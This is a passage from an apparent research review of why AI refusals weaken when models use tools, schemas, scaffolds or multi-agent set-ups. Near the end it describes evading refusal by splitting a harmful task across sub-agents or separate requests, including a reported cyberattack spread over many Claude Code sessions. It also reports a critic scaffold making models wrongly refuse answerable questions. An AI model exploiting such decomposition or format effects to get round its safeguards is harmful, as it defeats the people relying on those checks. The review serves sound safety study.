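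Something similar happens when people write in languages that are rare in the training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages and 43.9% in the rarest group. But a direction computed from the widely used languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, in most cases with an AUROC above 0.85. Harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. Raising the scores restored many refusals, and the rarer languages needed a larger increase. This refines the idea of mismatched generalisation by showing that refusal can fail to carry over to a new setting even when most of the information about harm does.

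### The format of tool descriptions

A schema for the contract assistant's email tool would give the tool's name, purpose and inputs in JSON, a machine-readable format of nested brackets and labelled fields. A few lines of plain text could give the same information. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice between the two formats affects the refusal score.

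Pan and colleagues paired 400 harmful requests with harmless versions that differed as little as possible, and computed a refusal direction from 70% of the pairs in chat form. In a preliminary test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% in a full agent set-up. They then added the parts of the agent set-up one after another and used the chat direction to score the remaining pairs. The table gives the AUROC for three small open models.

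| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat, lengthened with harmless text | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full agent input, tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent input, schemas with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

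The role description made almost no difference, which agrees with the KU Leuven result for agent-style instructions. Pan and colleagues attribute an average AUROC loss of 0.136 to the schemas, but that figure covers the whole change from plain chat to the full agent input, including the earlier steps. The step that adds the schemas lowered AUROC by about 0.10, still roughly three times the loss from the instructions for using tools. Extra length explains little of this loss, because chat prompts padded to about the same length as the full agent input kept most of their AUROC.

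The last two rows separate the format of a tool description from its meaning. Plain-text descriptions with the same content restored about half of the lost AUROC for Qwen and more than three-quarters for Llama and Mistral. Schemas whose words had been replaced with nonsense restored little or none. The models' scores therefore seem to depend more on a schema's format than on what the tool can do. Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training in tool use repeatedly pairs schemas with action, so that the format becomes a cue to act.

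Researchers tested whether the internal change affects behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the average shift in activations between plain-text and schema versions of the same harmful requests, then counteracted that shift while the model was responding to schemas. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. The shift therefore contributes to harmful calls in this model, but correcting it is a crude remedy, because doubling the strength of the correction made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

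A fixed answer format may also weaken refusal, even without tools. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions about hazardous subjects with multiple-choice versions. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, its activations were about three times closer to the refusal direction with the open version than with the multiple-choice version. The instruction to reply with a letter caused this difference, not the list of options. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern only weakly. A tool call also has a required format, so some of the apparent effect of tools may come from format in general.

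### Judging the request before the schema appears

Pan and colleagues turned their finding into a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same underlying model reads the request together with plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the model judges it safe, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which still uses the schemas. Otherwise the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal, which the model then continues.

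Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for AgentHarm's harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. It also cut the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%. Pan and colleagues ran a control that gave the judging step the original schemas, to measure how much of the gain came from plain text.

| Model | No safeguard | Judged with schemas | Judged with plain text (SafeKeep) |
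|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

On average, adding a judging step with schemas raised refusals to 45.0%, and switching to plain text added another 25.6 points. All of that second gain came from the two small open models, since Gemini gained 9 points from plain text and GPT-5.4 mini lost 9, which cancelled out. For the commercial models, most of the improvement came from adding the judging step.

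Plain text did make GPT-5.4 mini's judgements more accurate. Half of the test requests were legitimate, and the published accuracy figures imply that the model handled about 87% of them correctly with SafeKeep, compared with 57% when the judging step used schemas. But by the same calculation, adding SafeKeep to the four models lowered the share of legitimate requests they handled correctly from about 98% to 89%.

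### From a refusal in chat to an unsafe call

Averages can hide what happens to individual requests. A model might refuse 75 requests in chat and act safely on 75 with tools, but not on the same ones. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each request across settings. The team wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, grouped into 384 harmful and 384 harmless triples. Each triple contained three versions of one request: for chat without tools, for ordinary tool use, and for tool use with added pressure. A set of 20 fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one that retrieved protected health records or left out a required authorisation.

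Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

*D* = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. This measure compares separate runs of matching requests, whereas the GAP benchmark's score is based on whether a refusal and a forbidden call occur in the same run. Conditioned divergence counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so how often a model refuses does not by itself determine the value.

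| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Added pressure made a clear difference only for Qwen and Mistral, so most of the divergence was already present in ordinary tool use. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was in the middle of the range. Command R's low figure is weak evidence about its judgement, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

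Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat is a poor guide to safe action. This holds between models, since Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but behaved very differently with tools. For individual requests, however, a chat refusal is some evidence that the model will act safely with tools. The published rates imply that Llama made an unsafe call on about 48% of the harmful requests it had not refused in chat, compared with 23% of those it had. For Qwen, the figures were much closer, at about 62% and 52%.

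System prompts also affected conditioned divergence. Safety instructions reduced it in all five models, for example from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Encouraging tool use raised it for Mistral and Command R but lowered it for the other three.

The triples do not isolate the effect of tools, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The tool-use prompts named particular tools and the chat prompts did not, so the wording changed too. The KU Leuven study kept the task's wording fixed, so it is better evidence about which part of the scaffold matters.

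### Restoring the signal

Gupta and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model from its chat prompts. In four of the five models, harmful requests scored lower on this direction when tools were available. Llama-3.1-70B showed no clear change. Within each model, lower scores predicted a greater risk of an unsafe call, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the score helps cause unsafe calls or only predicts them. They used activation patching, recording each request's score in chat and then setting the score to that value during the matching run with tools. If a weak refusal signal were the only cause, the unsafe calls should have disappeared.

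| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

In four models, most of the unsafe calls remained after patching. Gemma was the exception, but it had made only about 40 unsafe calls before patching, and nearly all of its improvement came from not calling a tool. When the patched models called a tool, between 80% and 96% of their calls were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

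Raising the score had the same limit. A small increase reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its legitimate tool use. An increase large enough to remove nearly all the unsafe calls also removed about 90% of the legitimate ones.

The recovery may have been partial because something besides this signal matters, or because the researchers did not capture the signal well. A standard check tests whether interfering with a direction disturbs responses to harmless prompts, and the chosen direction passed it only in Command R. Refusal may also involve several directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, in which case restoring one would bring back only part of the behaviour.

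### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that when a model uses tools, it still retains information about harm internally, but its threshold for refusing rises. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who conclude that schemas weaken the refusal signal.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams name the directions they measure. Pan's and Gupta's teams compute a "refusal direction" by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Rodríguez's team does the same calculation but calls the result a "harm direction", and uses "refusal direction" for the difference between harmful requests that a model refused and those it carried out. Pan's and Rodríguez's teams tested two of the same models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of the chat direction fell from 0.927 to 0.740 in Pan's study when agent input replaced chat, and from 0.947 to 0.809 in Rodríguez's.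 For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.901 to 0.786 and from 0.943 to 0.896, respectively. The measurements broadly agree, though one team stresses how much separation is lost and the other how much remains.

Harm and refusal are hard to separate because models trained for safety refuse nearly every openly harmful test prompt in chat. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that in 14 of 15 models, the model had refused at least 95% of the harmful examples used to compute a harm direction, even after an attempt to add more that it had answered. For the same reason, Rodríguez and colleagues could compute a chat refusal direction for only two of their eight models. Studies that read different layers may also be measuring different mixtures of harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions for the two are closely aligned in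 the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused requests with equal harm scores less often with tools than in chat, which is the main evidence that tools raise the threshold for refusal. The gap was widest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores. In chat, five of the eight models would refuse half the time at a score lower than that of any harmful request in the test. With tools, all eight reached that refusal rate at a score within the range of the harmful requests.

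Harm scores fell with tools in the KU Leuven study, as they did for most of Gupta's models. But Rodríguez and colleagues also measured the shift along 400 random directions, and the shift along the harm direction was ordinary by comparison. Tools had changed the activations generally rather than the harm direction in particular. Gupta and colleagues report no such comparison, so the fall in their signal may also be part of a general shift.

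A weakness of the threshold account is that equal scores may not mean the same thing in chat and tool settings. Rodríguez and colleagues computed the harm direction separately for each setting and compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting scored 0.94 or more. If the harm direction differs between settings, the apparent rise in threshold may partly come from measuring along the wrong direction.

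If tools only weaken the refusal signal, returning the score to its chat level should bring refusals back, but if tools raise the threshold, the score would have to go above that level. The patching results from Gupta and colleagues count against the simple version of the weaker-signal account in four of five models. They do not establish the threshold account, because a loss spread over several directions would produce the same result. An experiment could settle the question by raising the score in small steps, first along one direction and then along several together, and counting the harmful and legitimate tool calls that remain at each step. If the threshold is higher, raising the score along one direction should eventually restore refusals without much loss of legitimate tool use. If refusal depends on several directions, restoring them together should work much better than raising the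 score further along one.

The role of the schema needs a separate test. Rodríguez and colleagues varied whether tools were visible but not how the input described them. Pan and colleagues varied the description but measured its effect on internal scores and a judging step, not on how often a working agent refuses. Giving the same agent the same tools in both formats and counting its harmful calls would show how much of the KU Leuven effect comes from the format.

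Neither account explains where the difference originates. Rodríguez and colleagues say they could not determine whether it comes from the original training on text, from safety training or from training in tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested one part of this question with seven open models and a tool that fetches web pages. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls the models made for harmful requests, so their words and actions were only loosely connected. Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included a tool call. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while legitimate tool use stayed at 95% or above. Refusal training in text can therefore carry over to tool use, contrary to the strictest reading of mismatched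 generalisation. In the other four models, the training damaged ordinary tool use. The researchers ran the training only once per model.

All of this internal evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion weights, because outside researchers cannot record the activations of closed models. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before calling a tool. In seven of the eight KU Leuven models, partly different sets of neurons contributed to the harm score in chat and with tools. Refusals also fell in the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which sends each piece of text through only some of its components, but the researchers could not confirm the same neuron pattern there.

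## How much of the measured difference is real?

A scaffold can lower a model's safety score without making the model behave less safely, because it can also change the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one of the largest controlled comparisons of models with and without scaffolds, contains a clear example. Gringras published the study in March 2026 and revised many of its figures in October.

Gringras tested six models on 2,617 items: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received every item in four set-ups, which produced 62,808 records: a direct call, a ReAct loop, a writer with a critic, and map-reduce delegation. The revised paper corrects two details. The ReAct loop did have tools, but only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and the writer revised its draft at most once.

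The items came from four tests. BBQ (800 items) measures social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third set (500) measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The last 500 items, from XSTest and OR-Bench, measure refusal. A model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, which are harmless.

Gringras publicly registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, so he could not quietly change them to suit the results. He later replaced the main statistical model and added a sixth AI model, and he reports both changes. To blind the scoring, software first removed traces of the scaffold from each response. Blinding mattered only for the refusal items, which another AI model judged, because software scored the rest against an answer key. Gringras excluded 2,696 records, leaving 60,112.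 Most of the excluded records were sycophancy responses that had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

### One extra failure in 14 queries

The models gave a safe or correct response to 75.9% of items in direct calls, 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had predicted that safety would fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex. Instead, the ReAct loop and the critic made almost no difference on average, and map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points.

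He converts these differences into a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm. For a drug, it is the number of patients who would have to take it for one more of them to suffer a side effect. For a scaffold, it is the number of queries that would produce one more failure than direct calls would:

number needed to harm = 1 / |failure rate with scaffold − failure rate without|

The number needed to harm is 1 divided by the measured difference. For map-reduce, this is 1 / 0.073, or about 14. The differences for ReAct and the critic are small, so their numbers are 133 and 119. A "harm" here can be as minor as a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the number depends on the mix of tests. For map-reduce, it is 5 on TruthfulQA alone and 12 on BBQ alone.

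### When a small average is misleading

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Gringras chose a limit of 2 points in advance and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −2 and +2. ReAct passed, with an interval of −1.2 to −0.3, and so did the critic, with −1.4 to −0.3. Neither interval includes zero, so both scaffolds probably did lower the average score, but by too little to matter by the 2-point limit.

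The individual tests give a different picture. The table shows the change from direct calls, in percentage points.

| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve results pass the equivalence test: ReAct on the first three tests and the critic on refusal. The critic's average is close to zero because its losses on BBQ nearly cancel its gains elsewhere.

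Those BBQ losses look like excessive caution. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the accompanying passage, and for others the right response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The critic lowered accuracy on the first kind from 84.9% to 67.9% and slightly raised it on the second. In a follow-up, Gringras ran a chain of four calls with different instructions. With neutral instructions, no model's BBQ score changed by more than 4 points. With strong instructions to look for bias, every model's score fell, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 (Mistral), and the models more often wrongly said that a passage lacked an answer. The scaffold's instructions had a real effect, but wrongly saying that there is no answer is unhelpful, which is a different problem from giving a biased answer.

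The refusal scores are the most direct evidence on whether scaffolds weaken refusal, but they are also the hardest to interpret. ReAct's fall of 5.2 points is well outside the 2-point limit, but it could mean that models answered more harmful requests or that they refused more harmless ones. Map-reduce's gain is just as ambiguous. GPT-5.2 improved, refusing 57.1% of the harmless requests in direct calls and 37.1% under map-reduce, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Since three-quarters of the items are harmless, a model that refuses less of everything can get a better score.

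### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Gringras writes in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (February 2026), his account of the project, that he found the problem by accident while tracing what each call in the pipeline received.

Suppose a passage mentions an older and a younger colleague, and a question asks which of them forgot a password. The options are the older colleague, the younger one and "the passage does not say", which is correct. In the map-reduce pipeline:

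1. The first call receives the whole item, including the options, and divides it into sub-questions.
2. Each worker receives only one sub-question, such as which colleague is more likely to forget a password. It does not see that "the passage does not say" is a possible answer, so it may guess.
3. The last call receives the original item with its options, along with the workers' answers, and may choose the option that matches the guess.

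The workers are therefore answering an open-ended question, although the test scores the result as multiple choice. In the runs that Gringras traced, answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the first call but only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. Some items had no options to begin with. On BBQ questions that the passage did not answer, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% in direct calls to 28.9% under map-reduce.

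Gringras then added the options to every worker's input, with an instruction to consider them, and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
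| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Opus, for example, lost 32 answers under map-reduce and regained 29 of them. The estimates are rough. GPT-5.2's is 40%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 67%.

Other results also suggest that the missing information mattered more than the extra steps. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without dividing the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered scores on the same items by 5.5 to 30 points. In a small test of 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, his pipeline lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, gave its workers the original question and lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

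In February Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The revised paper is rightly more cautious, because restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the options alone. Llama 4 showed no recovery, and the experiment did not include the sycophancy or refusal items.

The loss is still real for anyone who uses a pipeline like this one, because users get worse answers when workers do not receive information they need. It does not show that the model's safety training failed.

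### The effect of answer format

Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form to measure the effect of format separately. The first three rows of the table show results for safety tests, and the last two show results for knowledge tests, for comparison.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
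| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Changing the format raised the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The effect varied by model. On sycophancy, it was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus, which moved Opus from second place to first. By contrast, splitting the work over several calls made little difference when every call received the full question. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the split. In open form, the two totals were 843 and 837.

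Format may not explain the whole gap, because the scoring changed too. Software matched multiple-choice answers to a key, while an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient about everything would also have raised the knowledge scores, which did not rise. But the judge had separate instructions for each test, so it could have been lenient only on the safety items. The test of facts about AI is also a weak check, because it has only ten items and the confidence interval for its score change runs from −16 to +15 points.

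The reported format effect on BBQ shrank between versions. The February version gave a multiple-choice score of 83.0%, which made the gap about 16 points. The revised score of 94.3% reduces it to about 5 points.

### Opposite effects and overall scores

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but it had large and opposite effects on individual models. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Across all tests, DeepSeek and Opus each lost about 15 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 and Gemini gained about one. The average loss of 7.3 points is therefore a poor prediction for any particular model.

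Gringras also tested whether one overall safety score could rank the models reliably. He calculated a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in models' average scores reflects stable differences between the models rather than the particular tests and scaffolds in the study. A value near 1 means the ranking would probably hold up with other tests and scaffolds, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost uninformative. The result was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. With only five models and four tests, the data are too limited to show whether an overall score is useless or quite reliable.

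The choice of test accounted for 15.1% of the variation in individual results, and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. Scaffolds can still matter, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the 0.5% figure. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

### What the study does and does not rebut

These results undermine the claim that scaffolds weaken safety in general, and they show that a lower score inside a scaffold does not prove that the model is less safe. They are much weaker evidence about whether models carry out dangerous requests, because only 125 of the 2,617 items were requests that a model should refuse, and none of the tools could do any harm.

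The missing answer options cannot explain the loss of refusals in tool use either, because the harmful tasks that Rodríguez and colleagues gave to eight models had no answer options, and the wording of each task stayed the same when tools were added. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a scaffold can leave a model's answers to bias questions unchanged and still make it more likely to carry out a harmful task.

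The study also has a conflict of interest, which Gringras discloses. He built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on Opus, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Choices made while building the software could still have favoured Opus in ways this check would miss. A replication using software built without Opus would be more convincing.

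### Unable, unwilling or unsuccessful

A model without a tool may decline only because it cannot act, as sometimes happened in the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues. A study that counts such cases as judgements about harm will overstate how much adding the tool weakens the model's judgement.

Suppose a model without an email tool declines 90 of 100 harmful requests, 25 of them only because it cannot send email. With the tool, it declines 60, all because of the harm. The refusal rate has fallen by 30 points, but refusals because of harm have fallen by only 5, from 65 to 60. The 5-point figure is also uncertain, since a model that mentions a missing tool might have objected to the harm if it had been able to act. Testing matching legitimate requests helps reveal the problem, because a model that also declines many of those is probably responding to the missing tool.

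The opposite error is to credit a model with judgement when it often doesn't call tools even for legitimate requests. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R called a tool for only 40% of such requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

A lost refusal does not always become a harmful answer. In the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, the STELLA scaffold reduced GPT-5.6-Luna's explicit refusals from 89% to 67%, but the share of attempts that gave a harmful answer went from 6.0% to 4.7%. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would have suggested a serious decline in safety.

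### Counting several attempts

Some studies report the average share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Others report the share of requests that produce one in *at least one* of several attempts, which is usually higher. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a 5% chance of a harmful answer each time makes the chance of at least one in three attempts

1 − 0.95³ = 1 − 0.857 = 14.3%

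The second measure is almost three times the first, even though the model has not changed. Comparing one direct call with the best of three attempts in a scaffold would therefore show a large difference even if the scaffold itself had no effect.

Real attempts are often not independent, because some requests are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 requests half the time and never answers the other 90. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one answer in three attempts is 87.5% for the first 10 requests and zero for the rest, which averages to 8.75%. With an average of 5% per attempt, the overall chance of at least one answer in three attempts can range from 5%, if the same requests are answered every time, to 15%, if no request is answered more than once. Attempts are also linked when a later one builds on the response to an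 earlier one.

The chemistry study shows the same pattern. GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent gave harmful answers in 50% of attempts. If the attempts were independent and every request were equally likely to succeed, 87.5% of requests would get at least one harmful answer in three attempts. The actual figure was 72%. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. With one rewording of the requests, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average rate of harmful answers from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 36% to 40%.

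The average is the better measure for a product that gives each user one answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer is more relevant when a user can keep trying, or when a scaffold generates several outputs and selects one.

### Errors in scoring

Even mechanical scoring can produce large errors. While testing commercial toolkits, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on the questions about AI. The answer-extraction software had read the pronoun "I" as an option letter, and correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. In another case, scoring the last answer in each response instead of the first raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%, because its responses often discussed several options before choosing one.

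Refusals are harder to score than option letters. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but a model may use such a phrase and then help, or decline in other words. Many studies therefore ask another model to judge each response. To compare two judges, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

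If two judges each call 90% of responses safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

In Gringras's study, the keyword method and the AI judge had a kappa of 0.35 on the refusal items. Using keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. A second AI judge, Opus, agreed with the first on 94.7% of a sample (kappa 0.86). But when GPT-5.2 rescored a smaller sample from all four tests, its kappa was above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA and only 0.49 on the refusal items.

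Agreement between models does not show that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues report 97.4% agreement on refusals, but both of their judges were Claude models. Gringras did not have people rescore the responses, a check he says would strengthen his study. He cites earlier work in which leading models agreed with people more than 80% of the time but tended to favour longer answers and their own outputs. In the study of image-reading models, the judge agreed with people on 97% of responses, though in a sample of only 100.

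High overall agreement may still not be enough, because a judge can make more mistakes in one setting than in another. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful in both chat and a scaffold, and the judge recognises 90% of them in each setting. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless chat responses but 6% of harmless scaffold responses, which are longer and more technical. The measured rate of harmful responses will be about 5.5% in chat and 10.2% in the scaffold, although the true rate is the same. To detect this error, people need to check a sample from each setting separately.

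An error of that size could produce a difference of about 5 points, similar to the average effect of tools on the image-reading models. Much larger effects are harder to attribute to scoring error. Rodríguez and colleagues used an AI judge for chat and software that checked for harmful tool calls in the action condition, so the two settings had different sources of error. But Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%. For scoring error to account for that drop, the scoring would have to be wrong about most of the responses in at least one setting, or about a large share in both.

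## Why can a task be refused whole but answered in parts?

In the tests of tools and robots, the harmful request stayed whole. In decomposition, a person or program splits a task into parts, has a model handle each part separately, and then combines the results.

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, A, B and C, and honest people regularly ask for each one. A model given the whole task has evidence of what the pieces are for and may refuse. If it is given only A, it sees the same text an honest user would send, so it can't infer the harmful purpose however carefully it reads.

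Suppose a service has a million honest users, each with a 1% chance of needing A and the same chance of needing B and of needing C. Another ten users want all three for the harmful task. About 10,010 people will ask for A, and ten of them mean harm, so refusing A would turn away 1,000 honest users for every harmful one. If the honest needs are independent, only about one honest user will ask for all three (1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1). If the service could connect the requests, it would see about eleven people ask for all three, ten of whom mean harm.

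But real needs are rarely independent. If A, B and C all belong to one profession, perhaps 1,000 honest specialists need all three, and only 1% of the people who ask for all three mean harm. Connecting the requests helps only if the combination is unusual among honest users.

### Division by a person and by software

A person may deliberately divide a task so that no single request reveals the purpose of the whole. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers spread a cyberattack over many separate interactions with Claude Code.

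An orchestrator divides tasks for ordinary reasons. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for building personal assistants in which each sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only its result. This keeps the orchestrator's context from filling up as tasks become more complex, but a sub-agent may never receive the user's full request.

When an orchestrator splits up a task, its builder can change it to pass the user's full request to every sub-agent. That remedy doesn't work when a person splits up the task to hide its purpose, because no one can make them disclose it.

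Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied what happens when an orchestrator divides up a task. They gave complete harmful requests to a single GPT-4o agent and to teams in which GPT-4o filled every role. The table shows the results for 100 browser tasks and 160 programming tasks.

| Set-up | Refused while planning | Refused later | Some harmful steps | Completed the harmful task |
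|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Browser: orchestrator and one sub-agent | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Browser: orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% |
| Code: single agent | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| Code: orchestrator and one sub-agent | 53% | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Code: orchestrator and two specialists | 14% | 36% | 24% | 26% |

The browser specialists almost never refused, which makes sense if they can infer little about the purpose of a click from an instruction to click a button. The programming specialists refused much more often, probably because they can infer more about the purpose from a request for code.

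Missing context does not explain the whole change. The orchestrator received the full request in every team, yet it refused 94% of the browser tasks with one sub-agent and 40% with two specialists. Something about its role, perhaps the instruction to assign work to specialists, seems to have made it refuse less often, but the experiment did not test the cause.

Results from other arrangements only partly support the missing-context explanation. When the agents worked as equals and each had the full objective, they completed 7% of the harmful browser tasks, fewer than the single agent. But they completed 20.6% of the harmful programming tasks, more than twice the single agent's share. Agents completed the most programming tasks, 42.5%, when they worked in a chain and each received only the previous agent's output.

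GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones did much better. In Hagag and colleagues' summary, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the programming tasks. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists, while Llama-70B rose from 27% to 42%. A model that reliably refuses can stop a task when it is the orchestrator, because it never delegates any part of a request it has refused. That protection disappears when a person divides the task first, because then no model receives the whole request.

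*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a single researcher's 2026 workshop paper, tested a mixture of these situations. It spread harmful requests over several files and, in some conditions, had sub-agents read the files. Across five models and 11 conditions, the results depended strongly on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 (higher is worse) in one condition with sub-agents. Gemma 4 31B stayed near zero with sub-agents but became more compliant when a single agent read the files. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted the harmful requests in every condition.

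The workshop study builds on a standard from *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) that if a model responds safely to one form of a request, it should respond safely to every form with the same meaning. A model can in principle meet that standard when all the files end up in one context window, because together they mean the same as the original request. When the pieces go to separate contexts, no single input has that meaning, so a model could fully meet the standard and still answer A, B and C.

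### Safe alone, unsafe together

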